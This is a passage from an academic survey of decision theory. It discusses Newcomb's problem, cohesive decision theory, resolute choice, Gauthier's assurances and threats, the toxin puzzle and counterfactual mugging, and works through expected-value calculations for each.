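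The principle does not help causal theorists in this way with the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. Binding herself to take only one box cannot change what is in it, so a causal theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes and typically leaves with $1,000. Meacham concludes that anyone who accepts the Binding Principle can no longer use either counterexample, and that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument again favours evidential over causal theory. This is awkward for Arntzenius, a causal theorist who co-wrote the paper from which Meacham draws the principle.

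Wells has another objection to blaming the losses on agents' inability to bind themselves. If neither group can bind itself, that shared inability cannot explain why one group does worse than the other, which is what needs explaining.

Since Meacham rejects the principle, he thinks the argument doesn't support evidential theory over causal theory. He says that cohesive theory avoids the argument. This is true of the evidential version in all the cases so far. But the causal version, as explained earlier, sometimes recommends taking both boxes, and then its followers end up as poor as other causal theorists.

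### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene gives a more general reason for taking the riches seriously. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a treatment. An experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and controls for whatever does not depend on it. Decision theorists use thought experiments instead of trials, but they must also choose what to vary.

One possibility is to vary the act. The experiment then begins when the agent can act, and the experimenter holds the contents of the boxes fixed because her act does not affect them. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, whether or not she can see inside. Greene prefers to vary the decision theory, starting the experiment before the prediction, when she can adopt a theory. Adopting a theory that recommends taking one box leads the predictor to put the million in that box, so the contents are an effect of the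 theory and the experimenter must let them vary. Agents with a one-box theory tend to get the million, again whether or not they can see inside.

In these experiments, he requires agents to have credences that match the objective chances and unlimited ability to calculate, so that false beliefs and slow thinking do not distort the results. The rewards also must not depend directly on which theory an agent holds. If a demon killed all causal theorists, their deaths would not be evidence against their theory, just as a trial in which someone poisoned the treated patients would not be evidence against a flu treatment. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds to the predicted act, whichever theory leads to it.

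With these conditions, the argument also avoids the objection that it proves too much. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, observes that people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Greene's experiment doesn't favor buying one either, because a policy of flying first class does not make anyone rich. It also favors smoking in the lesion case, since neither refraining nor adopting a theory that recommends refraining will remove the lesion.

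Greene's main reason for testing theories is that weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, but "it is odd to regard her rationality as a further hindrance". He uses the test to assess three existing theories:

- David Gauthier's proposal is that an agent should do something now if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included it would have maximized expected utility. Gauthier does not specify the earlier time. The proposal favours one box if we choose a time before the prediction and both boxes if we choose a time after it.
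- Edward McClennen ties the evaluation to the moment when the agent actually resolved to follow the plan. In the usual story, however, she hears about the prediction only when she is offered the boxes. She has had no chance to resolve on anything, so she takes both.
- Meacham replaces the actual resolution with a hypothetical one, which solves McClennen's problem. That leaves Greene's complaint, described earlier, about the causal version's reliance on an initial credence that the prediction is still to come. Moving the prediction closer to the start of the period in which she might find herself could change the advice, although adopting a one-box theory would pay just as well as before.

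Greene finds none of the three entirely satisfactory. His own test does not cover cases where the prediction was made before the agent's birth, because no theory she adopts can influence that prediction. He says such an experiment would measure the merits of whatever produced the agent. Meacham uses a case of this kind to show that binding cannot rescue the causal theorist, but Greene would therefore not count it against her.

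### Blue eyes

Wells argues instead that one-boxers get richer because they have better opportunities. In a case called Bluecomb, an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue collects a million each time and Green collects $1,000, but Blue chooses badly, because Blue could get another $1,000 every month by taking both boxes.

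Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor scans each agent's brain for a property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E usually have the chance to win a million, while people without it usually don't. The difference in their wealth reflects this difference in opportunity and doesn't show who chose well.

How close the comparison is depends on where E comes from. Nobody gets blue eyes by adopting a decision theory. If E is similarly fixed, and merely inclines people to take one box, one-boxers in Greene's experiment also deserve no credit for the million. But if adopting a one-box theory gives an agent E before the scan, her theory causes her wealth, which does not happen in Bluecomb. Wells could still insist that E is beyond her control when she finally chooses, and that we do not judge a decision by circumstances the agent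 cannot control.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues against the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to make more than $1,000. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own, but a hidden device would have forced her to do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of these cases, on which the device deprives the agent of alternatives, cannot also defend two-boxers by saying they lacked the opportunity to make more.

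### A game with equal opportunities

If unequal opportunities make the comparison unfair, we can use a game that gives everyone the same opportunities. In Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. A predictor then predicts whether she will buy it and controls a light. The light goes on if the box contains the cheque and the prediction is "free", and stays off if the box contains the invoice and the prediction is "buy". Otherwise, a second coin toss decides. The agent may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

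Suppose the agent treats the predictor as perfect. If the light is on and she buys the box, the prediction was "buy", and the light would have been off with an invoice inside, so she must have the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the invoice. Similar reasoning when the light is off gives these evidential values:

| Light | Buys the box | Takes it for free |
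|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 ≈ $2,667 |
| Off | 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000 ≈ −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential theorist who looks will buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she values buying it at 1/2 × 3,000 − 1/2 × 7,000 = −$2,000 and taking it for free at 1/2 × 6,000 − 1/2 × 4,000 = $1,000. So she pays $2,000 to stop herself from looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist declines to pay, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Since the coin toss gave both the same chances, Wells concludes that the difference must come from their decisions and gives up evidential theory.

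The point does not extend to evidential cohesive theory. The coin determines what is in the box whatever plan the agent follows, so buying the box costs $3,000 under any plan and gains her nothing. Her best plan is to look at the light and then take the box, both for free, which is worth $1,000. She does exactly as well as the causal theorist in this game.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

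Any comparison of riches has to be between people who face the same choice. Schwarz distinguishes three ways of deciding when they do, and each produces different winners:

| Held fixed | Ordinary Newcomb problem | Visible contents | Baseball bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | One-boxers | One-boxers | Yankees backers |
| The agent's information when she chooses | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Red Sox backers |
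| Everything relevant outside her control when she chooses | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | No comparison possible |

The last entry reflects the oddity noted earlier, that the result of the game and the announcement together leave only one possible bet. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, uses the second method, and Schwarz prefers the third. Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his preference without assuming something his opponents deny, and he thinks they are in the same position. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causal theorist change the measure instead, treating the wealth an agent creates over the long run, rather than the wealth she ends up with, as the sign of rational choice.

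A fair test should at least hold fixed whatever the thing being tested cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns more when we test acts, because an act cannot affect what is in the boxes. One-boxing earns more when we test theories that the agent adopts before the prediction, because the theory can affect the contents. Both results are correct, so comparing earnings cannot settle whether rationality is about choosing good acts or having a good theory.

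Evidential cohesive theory does well by the first method almost by definition. It ranks plans by their average return, calculated from the agent's initial credences, so if those credences are accurate, no group that follows another plan will be richer on average. This is the circularity that Wells found in the argument from average returns, applied here to plans. An agent who sees that the box is empty already knows that she is one of the unlucky five per cent. She can agree that her plan had the best average return and still ask why she should leave the $1,000.

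## Must the agent have made the plan?

Under cohesive decision theory, the agent facing the empty box should leave the $1,000 whether or not she resolved in advance to do so, even if she first heard of the boxes a minute ago. Greene groups Meacham's theory with those of Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman because all four link rationality closely to success. But the other three give a role to plans, assurances and intentions that the agent actually formed.

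### Three ways to face a later choice

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, uses a tree with two choices to show how people can differ in the way they treat their own later decisions. The following numbers fit his tree. Anna has an exam tomorrow morning and an invitation to a party tonight. She decides in the afternoon whether to go, and if she goes, she decides at ten o'clock whether to leave. By then her preferences will have changed:

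| Outcome | Value to her in the afternoon | Value to her at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and leaves at ten | 10 | 5 |
| Stays at home | 6 | 3 |
| Goes and stays late | 2 | 8 |

A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan she likes best without asking whether she will carry it out. If Anna is myopic, she goes to the party meaning to leave at ten, but at ten she prefers to stay, so she gets the outcome she ranked lowest that afternoon.

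A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. If Anna is sophisticated, she realizes she would stay late if she went out, so she stays at home and gets 6. If a friend offers to take her home at ten, whatever she says by then, for a fee worth 1 unit, she accepts and gets 9. Ulysses makes the same kind of choice when he has himself tied to the mast.

A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and then acts on it because she adopted it. If Anna is resolute, she goes to the party, leaves at ten and gets 10 without paying anyone.

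Resolute choice violates a principle that McClennen calls separability. Separability requires an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history. If someone with Anna's preferences at ten were simply offered a choice between leaving and staying, she would stay, so separability requires Anna to stay. Standard decision theory satisfies the principle, but cohesive theory violates it, since an agent who found $1,000 next to an empty box would have no reason to leave the money if there were no predictor.

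McClennen argues that an agent who accepts separability cannot really cooperate with her later self. She can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it, as she would with a stranger. She is also ready to drop a plan even if she has learned nothing new since making it. Eve, a sophisticated chooser, is in this position in Satan's Apple, where she foresees only that she will take every slice.

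### Can a resolution be carried out?

McClennen has a practical argument for resolute choice, because a sophisticated chooser pays the friend a fee for a service that a resolute chooser performs herself. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he considers the reply that the cheaper plan is not available because people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. On this view, anyone who sets out to be resolute will end up behaving like a myopic chooser.

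This looks too strong as a claim about human behaviour. In an experiment that Hey reports, subjects made two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were myopic or naive. These results suggest that people can stick to a plan, but not that they are rational to do so.

McClennen's argument that it is rational to stick to the plan depends on both selves gaining. In the afternoon, Anna prefers going to the party and leaving at ten to staying at home, by 10 to 6. At ten she still prefers it, by 5 to 3. Her later self therefore does better if Anna is resolute than if she is sophisticated. A defender of separability will reply that at ten Anna is already at the party and can no longer stay at home. Of the two outcomes still open to her, staying late is worth 8 and leaving is worth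 5. The two sides disagree about whether an outcome she can no longer reach should affect her choice.

Anna's preferences change, while Eve's stay the same. McClennen's main concern also differs from Eve's problem. In his chapter *Connections* (1990), he describes resolute choice as a solution for agents who have trouble keeping to their plans because the way they evaluate options does not fit expected utility theory. Gauthier's examples are closer to Eve's because his agents have the same aim throughout.

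### Keeping an assurance

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the second farmer will help first only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, helping would only leave him worse off.

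If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, he will not help, and he knows this now. He therefore cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will. He is also a poor liar, so he harvests alone.

One might say that he has done as well as a rational person can in his situation. Gauthier objects that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that weakness or a lack of talent might. A rational person chooses among her possible acts according to her reasons. If choosing in a certain way predictably makes her life go worse, she may be wrong about what her reasons are.

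Gauthier proposes that we judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes, including the acts it makes possible. A farmer who would honour an assurance to return help can give it sincerely, and can then get help with his harvest. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should help in return, even though by then he would gain by refusing.

Gauthier does not think people should keep every commitment. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks she should break the promise if the meeting matters little. In his view, an agent should choose among the acts compatible with a commitment if she expects her life to go at least as well if she keeps it as it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. Otherwise, she should do whatever is now best.

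Gauthier's test can require an agent to keep a commitment even if a better one was available. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object worth $120 to her, when she should have known that the seller would accept $50. Once she has the object, she may be able to avoid paying without penalty. By this test she should pay, because she gains $20 and would have gained nothing by making no offer. Cohesive theory is less clear about this case, because her best plan is to offer $50 and pay it, and that plan never leads to her owing $100. As in the button game, the rule taken literally then permits her to do anything once she owes $100, including keep the money.

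### Carrying out a failed threat

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. In another of his stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If his neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not carry it out. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

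The difference is that an agent has to honour an assurance only after it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. When the first farmer has to return his neighbour's help, he already has the benefit he wanted, whereas the farmer whose threat has failed has gained nothing by it.

Assurances can also turn out badly. Gauthier describes a harvest in which the value of cooperation depends on chance. If the farmer returns his neighbour's help, he ends up with 8 with a probability of 0.8 and with 0 otherwise. Without cooperation, he gets 5. Promising to help whatever happens is worth

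0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

to him, so he would like to be able to make that promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him with 0, and the test tells him to break it. He can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if both help, 0 if he helps and gets nothing in return, and 9 if he does not help at all. A conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who therefore declines.

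Gauthier had earlier held a view that avoids this result. He thought an agent should carry out a commitment that was reasonable given what she knew when she made it, even if it turns out badly. He gave up this view because an agent makes a threat believing it is the best thing to do, and when the threat fails, she learns that this belief was false.

Gauthier argues that an act that leaves the agent worse off can still be rational if it is part of a beneficial policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Even if one act of retaliation costs more than it gains, retaliating is rational if the policy has deterred enough price cuts to leave the firm better off than it would have been without the policy. An agent can accept risky assurances on the same basis. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on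 the agent if they failed, because no benefit from the wider policy could make up for carrying one out.

Cohesive theory has no such limit. For example, an opponent who can tell what an agent would do will cause her a loss of 10 unless she is prepared to retaliate. If she is prepared, there is a 99 per cent chance that he will leave her alone and a 1 per cent chance that he will harm her anyway, in which case she retaliates and loses 500 in total. The plan to retaliate has an expected loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5, compared with 10 for the plan never to retaliate. If her initial credences match these chances, the cohesive rule requires her to retaliate after the threat has failed to deter him, even though she would then lose 500 instead of 10.

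By Gauthier's test, she should not retaliate, since she would have lost only 10 without the threat. This means she cannot make the threat sincerely, so she loses 10 for certain. Gauthier admits that his account does not always let an agent do as well as possible. He thinks no account of reasons can ensure that acting on those reasons looks best from every point in time, because an agent's reasonable expectations change.

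### Why settle a question in advance?

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman starts from more ordinary uses of planning, where plans settle practical questions about the future. Someone who has decided to visit her sister on Friday can stop asking whether to go and start working out how, for instance by looking for a train. She can also rule out conflicting options, such as other invitations for Friday, without weighing each of them against the visit.

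Bratman holds that planning is subject to norms of rationality. An agent's plans should be consistent with one another and stable over time, and she should intend the means she needs to carry them out. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. If the traveller reopened her decision whenever another option looked attractive, she would lose much of the benefit of having made it.

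These are good reasons to be an agent who makes plans and seldom reconsiders them, but they do not explain why she should keep to a particular plan once she has reconsidered it and found something better. Bratman acknowledges that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain the force of the norms in the particular case.

The gap matters most when the agent expects to be tempted. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, discusses someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards, and adopts a rule in advance to protect the work. If what she most wants at dinner is another glass of wine, it is puzzling how she could rationally follow the rule. *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief* describes a possible answer, that her original intention is an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain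 other reasons. But if she reconsiders at dinner, those other reasons may still appear to favour changing course.

### The toxin puzzle

These views have different implications for a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy scholar offers to put a million dollars in someone's bank account at midnight if he believes that she then intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting insincere intentions. The payment depends only on what he believes at midnight, so by eight she will already have the money or have missed it.

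Suppose avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to her. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves her $990,000 better off than doing neither. At eight, though, drinking will cost her $10,000 and gain her nothing. Under standard decision theory, she should therefore not drink. If she knows she will follow the theory, she cannot form the intention tonight, however much she wants to.

A sophisticated chooser looks for a way to bind herself. Gauthier imagines her spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as evidence of her intention, the arrangement would be worth an unpleasant night. A resolute chooser avoids this trouble by deciding to drink and then drinking.

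Gauthier also thinks she should drink. The intention passes his test because keeping to it leaves her with $990,000, whereas she would have had nothing if she hadn't formed it. He argues that critics who would approve of the couch should prefer a simple decision, which is a cheaper way to get the same money. He answers the charge that drinking would be mad by saying that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

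Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. He thinks the agent will have no good reason to drink the toxin when the time comes, and that if she can see this, she cannot form the intention to drink it by deliberating. In later work he also asks how an agent would look back on abandoning her intention. She may regret taking an extra glass at dinner the next morning, but she has nothing to regret if she already has the million and doesn't drink the toxin.

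Parfit (2001) makes a more general objection to Gauthier. It could be in our interests to have a certain disposition, and rational to acquire it, but still irrational to act on it. On this view, the rational thing for her to do tonight would be to make herself irrational in this way, if she knew how.

Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent, but he thinks its appeal comes from a mistaken comparison with belief. A belief held without evidence is unjustified even if it benefits the believer, because truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on their usefulness. He sees no reason to think that particular acts have a similar standard. If the purpose of deliberation is to make the agent's life go well, and one way of deliberating does this better than another, he thinks we should call the better way rational. Parfit's supporters can reply that particular acts do have such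 a standard, which is whether they serve the agent's aims when she performs them.

MacIntosh (2022) argues that Gauthier's theory does not deliver the results Gauthier wants, and that it and the received theory count the same acts as rational. MacIntosh proposes instead that when forming an intention would advance an agent's aim, she should first revise the aim into one that carrying out the intention would serve. In the toxin case, she would come to want to drink the toxin. Drinking it at eight would then fit her values at that time, so there would be no need to explain why an earlier plan should override them.

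### What would the cohesive rule say about the toxin?

Meacham does not discuss the toxin, and what his rule recommends depends on how we describe her options. If forming the intention is an act like any other, one available plan is to form it tonight and not drink the toxin tomorrow. This plan would earn the full million, so it would rank above drinking. But if she knows that she will follow the plan, she knows she will not drink, and so cannot form the intention.

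Gauthier avoids this difficulty by considering only courses of action that the agent could choose as a whole. Someone can sincerely intend to drink and later change her mind, but she cannot choose that combination in advance. A cohesive theorist needs a similar restriction. If the agent's intention at midnight has to match her plan for the morning, a plan of drinking is worth $990,000 and a plan of not drinking is worth nothing. The cohesive rule then implies, as Gauthier holds, that she should form the intention and drink.

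A small change to the story makes them disagree. Suppose the scholar never announces his offer. At midnight he examines her while she sleeps, works out whether she would drink the toxin if he explained everything in the morning, and pays her if she would. At eight he tells her that the money is in her account and hands her the glass.

She has formed no intention and given no assurance, so Gauthier's theory leaves her free to refuse, which is now best for her. Resolute choice doesn't require her to drink either, because she has made no resolution. On the evidential version of cohesive theory she should drink, because people whose plan is to drink in such a situation typically get the million. If resolute choice also counted hypothetical resolutions, it would be very similar to Meacham's rule.

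Meacham contrasts his rule with the other three theories on this point, and adds that it requires neither willpower nor foresight. But the contrast over willpower is less sharp than he suggests. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen regards weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality", so for him keeping a resolution is part of reasoning well. And the woman who wakes with the glass in front of her may find drinking it just as hard as someone who resolved the night before to drink it.

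### A plan that Eve can still revise

As Meacham notes, actual plans have the advantage that they can oblige Eve to stop, while cohesive theory only permits it. But if she has made no plan, the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen cannot require her to follow one.

Suppose Eve has planned to take ten slices and refuse the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues object to plans that can still be revised, and their objection applies at slice 11, because that slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others.

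A resolute chooser can answer that this argument assumes separability, since it implies that Eve should treat slice 11 as she would if she had never made a plan. She knew when she made the plan that slice 11 would be worth taking on its own, and she has learned nothing since. If that was not reason enough to plan on taking it, she can deny that it is reason enough to take it now.

Gauthier's test supports Eve's keeping to her plan. If she keeps to it, she ends up with about 0.999, whereas without any plan she would have taken every slice and ended up with −9. A plan to take eleven slices would have been slightly better, but that does not matter, for the same reason that it did not matter that the buyer could have offered $50. The test compares her plan only with having none, so it can still support stopping even though she has no best plan.

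Eve could do better than stopping at ten slices by taking slice 11 and then stopping, which is a difficulty for the resolute chooser. The resolute chooser may reply that if this were a good reason to depart from the plan once, it would be a good reason at every later slice, and she would lose Eden by acting on it every time. But Eve is certain that taking slice 11 will not influence what she does later. If she stops at ten, she therefore gives up a little apple for the sake of consistency, even though taking it would do her no harm. Someone who accepts separability will not regard consistency as a reason to do so.

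A cohesive agent can answer the objection about revision without claiming that making a plan gives her a new reason to follow it. She can reconsider as often as she likes, because her ranking of the plans never changes. When one plan is best, as in the case of the visible boxes, the ranking is enough to determine what she should do. In Eve's case no plan is best, so Eve must actually decide on a plan, or select one in some other way, to settle where she stops.

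## Which earlier standpoint counts, and why should it have authority now?

A cohesive agent always ranks plans by what Meacham calls her initial credences and utilities, but he could mean several things by that. The choice between them can reverse the theory's advice, as a puzzle from the online forum LessWrong shows.

### A toss that the agent has already lost

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a being called Omega tells an agent that a fair coin it just tossed landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. Omega is completely honest and can predict what she would do in situations that never arise. She will not meet it again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

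If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay. But she first hears of it after the coin has landed. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing at that point. Paying would cost her $100 and would neither cause nor indicate any gain she still considers possible.

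Before the toss, the plan of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the plan of refusing is worth nothing. More generally, let p be the credence in heads, given that Omega plays this game, from whichever standpoint we use to rank the plans. In the evidential version of cohesive theory, paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

This is positive if p is above 100/10,100, or just under 1 per cent. It does not matter how unlikely Omega is to exist, because the two plans do equally well in worlds without the game. A cohesive agent therefore pays if her standpoint leaves even a small chance of heads, and refuses if it already includes knowledge of the result.

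*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. One answer is that the coin was fair, so from the standpoint before the toss, each result had a probability of one half. But this does not explain why someone who knows the result should use that standpoint.

### The moment of binding

For Arntzenius and colleagues, the agent's own standpoint when she binds herself is the one that counts. It needs no special authority over her later choices, because binding removes those choices. The agent in the mugging could not bind herself beforehand, so on their view she should act on her present credences and keep the $100.

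To extend this standpoint to agents who could never bind themselves, we would have to imagine an opportunity to do so and decide when it would have occurred. She should pay if we put it a minute before the toss, but refuse if we put it a minute after she learns the result. Greene found the same gap in Gauthier's proposal.

Objective Bayesians hold that a body of evidence determines which credences are rational, while subjective Bayesians allow rational people with the same evidence to differ. They may disagree about what the agent should have believed at a given time, but neither of these general views about rational credence gives a reason to choose the standpoint of one earlier time over another.

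### The agent's first credences

If we take the term literally, an agent's initial credences are the ones she started life with, so they depend on her biography. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because it seems arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last.

First credences can also reflect evidence. *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* (Meacham 2016), which is about revising beliefs rather than choosing acts, describes a robot that already has information in its memory when it is first switched on. We can adapt this to the mugging. An engineer switches on one robot an hour before Omega's toss, and it later learns that the coin landed tails. An hour after the toss, she switches on a second robot with the result already in its memory. The robots now have the same beliefs and goals, but if first credences are the standard, the first should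 pay and the second should refuse. It is hard to see why their start times should matter so much.

Some agents may have no first credences. Meacham's examples include an immortal being who has always existed. Other agents may start with credences that break the laws of probability, or that leave out theories they have not yet thought of.

An objective Bayesian can object that first credences are often mistaken, and that coming first doesn't make them a good guide to action. A subjective Bayesian has fewer grounds for criticizing an unusual but coherent starting point. But she should still be troubled by the robots, since they differ only in the evidence they started with.

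### Credences without evidence

Meacham finds it more attractive to use the agent's ur-prior, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians think people's ur-priors can differ. Either way, the two robots no longer differ merely because of when the engineer switched them on, since an ur-prior excludes all evidence, including the result of the toss.

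The two schools will often agree about the coin. Many Bayesians accept something like David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credence in an outcome to match what she takes its chance to be, unless she has evidence about how things turned out. Since Omega tosses a fair coin, this principle makes the ur-prior credence in heads one half, so the agent should pay.

They may differ, however, about what else she might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and let q be her ur-prior credence that it will be No-mega. The expected value of planning to pay Omega is (1 − q) × $4,950, and that of planning to refuse is q × $10,000. Paying is the better plan only if q is below about 0.33. If the two beings are equally likely, as another commenter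 suggests, she should refuse.

Omega is standing in front of her and she has no evidence of any No-mega, but she has learned this since the start, so she may not use it to rank plans. An objective Bayesian has to hold that q has a correct value, even if nobody knows how to calculate it. For a subjective Bayesian, two equally rational people could meet Omega in the same circumstances, and one should pay while the other should refuse.

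It is also unclear whether anyone could have no evidence. On one of Lewis's accounts, a person's evidence consists of the possibilities that fit her perceptual experience and memories. She would then always have some evidence, so an ur-prior would describe a state she could never be in. Besides treating ur-priors as first credences, Meacham considers two ways to define them without assuming that anyone was ever in such a state.

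On the first account, an ur-prior is any probability function that, when conditionalized on the agent's evidence at any time in her life, gives her credences at that time. This has the advantage of assuming very little, but many functions may fit. If a robot has always known that the coin landed tails, then for any x above 0 and up to 1, some function that fits its history gives tails a probability of x. Functions that give tails a probability below about 0.99 favour paying, and the rest favour refusing. We can rule out many of these functions by requiring an ur-prior to satisfy norms such as the Principal Principle.

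The other way identifies the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, which are roughly what she finds plausible apart from her evidence. These standards might be her dispositions to form beliefs, or her opinions about what she should believe given different bodies of evidence. Meacham thinks the most promising rule for belief uses the closest rational approximation to these standards.

If cohesive theory used the agent's evidential standards as its "earlier" standpoint, that standpoint would be part of her present state of mind rather than an earlier one, which makes its authority less mysterious. But her standards can change. For example, she might come to care less about whether a theory is simple and more about whether it unifies different phenomena. She might then carry out the first half of one plan and the second half of another. An objective Bayesian can avoid this by holding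 that only one set of standards is rational, so a rational agent's standards never change.

### The credences of an ideal subject

Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham that the initial credences could be those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This makes cohesive theory similar to ideal observer theories, which explain what someone should do in terms of an idealized judge's attitudes. An agent whose own first credences were foolish would no longer have to act on them. Which standpoint counts would depend instead on our account of what makes a subject ideal.

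The difficulty is deciding how much of the agent's situation the ideal subject shares. If she starts out with all the agent's present evidence, she already knows that the coin landed tails, and her best plan is to refuse. If she has only the evidence the agent started with, the two robots again get different advice. If she has no evidence, she has the ur-prior, at least for an objective Bayesian.

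A subjective Bayesian recognizes many possible ideal subjects and has to choose among them. One option is the subject whose credences are closest to the agent's own first credences. But two subjects may be equally close, and Meacham finds that every natural way of handling such ties in a rule for belief has a drawback. One version of the rule lets the agent switch between the tied subjects from one moment to the next. Another requires her to follow a particular one, although it is no better than the others. Switching would be especially damaging in cohesive theory, whose purpose is to coordinate an agent's choices over time.

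### What she now thinks her initial credences were

Meacham's second formula averages over the agent's current hypotheses about her initial credences. This can make her choice depend on information that seems irrelevant.

Suppose that a robot cannot remember when the engineer switched it on. It is 98 per cent confident that its first credences already included the result of Omega's toss, and 2 per cent confident that they gave heads a probability of one half. The plan of paying then has a value of

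0.98 × (−100) + 0.02 × 4,950 = $1

so it should pay. If the engineer then shows it a certificate proving that she switched it on after the toss, with the result in its memory, it should refuse. The certificate contains no new information about the coin, Omega's honesty or the value of money.

If "initial credences" means the ur-prior, the average reflects a different kind of uncertainty. An objective Bayesian who is unsure about her ur-prior is unsure what rationality requires of someone without evidence. A subjective Bayesian may also be unsure what is distinctive about her own outlook. The certificate would then make no difference, but the robot would have to act on a weighted average of philosophical hypotheses.

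### Initial or current values

The choice of utilities needs its own justification. Meacham's first formula uses the agent's initial utilities and the second uses her current ones, but one could combine either set with any of the credences discussed so far.

Values have no obvious counterpart to the ur-prior. If an agent has always conditionalized, her evidence explains how her credences have changed, so it makes sense to ask what they would be without it. But someone who loses interest in trains need not have learned anything about trains. Objective Bayesianism does not help either, because it concerns which credences the evidence supports. The literal counterpart would be the utilities the agent started with, but a woman of forty has little reason to serve the tastes she had as a baby. Meacham also mentions the initial utilities of an ideal subject, but using those requires an account of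 what such a subject would value.

Using her current utilities avoids binding her to tastes she has outgrown, but it can lead her to abandon a plan that she once had good reason to want. Suppose that Omega tossed its coin years ago and that the prize for heads was a set of opera tickets, which she would then have valued at $10,000. She has since lost all interest in opera. The plan of paying is worth $4,950 by her utilities at the time of the toss. By her current utilities, the tickets are worth nothing, so the plan is worth −$50 and she should refuse to pay. Her earlier self therefore could not rely on her to carry out the plan, and if Omega could foresee her refusal, it would not have given her the tickets after heads, when she still wanted them.

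### Predictions made before the standpoint

The calculations so far use the evidential version of cohesive theory. In the causal version, the advice also depends on whether following a plan can influence the prediction. Following a plan cannot do so in Meacham's example, where the predictor acts before the agent is born. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain that the plan a causal theorist favours in advance depends on when she evaluates it. If the predictor examines the agent's DNA at birth, causal theory recommends a plan of taking both boxes whenever the plan is evaluated after that.

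The same thing happens in the mugging. Suppose that Omega predicts her answer from her DNA at birth, and let r be her credence that it predicted she would pay. Her two plans then have these causal values:

- Paying is worth 0.5 × r × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100.
- Refusing is worth 0.5 × r × 10,000.

Refusing is better by $50 whatever the value of r, even though she evaluates the plans from before the toss. The evidential version still favours paying if the DNA test is reliable, because being someone who would pay is good evidence that Omega predicted she would pay.

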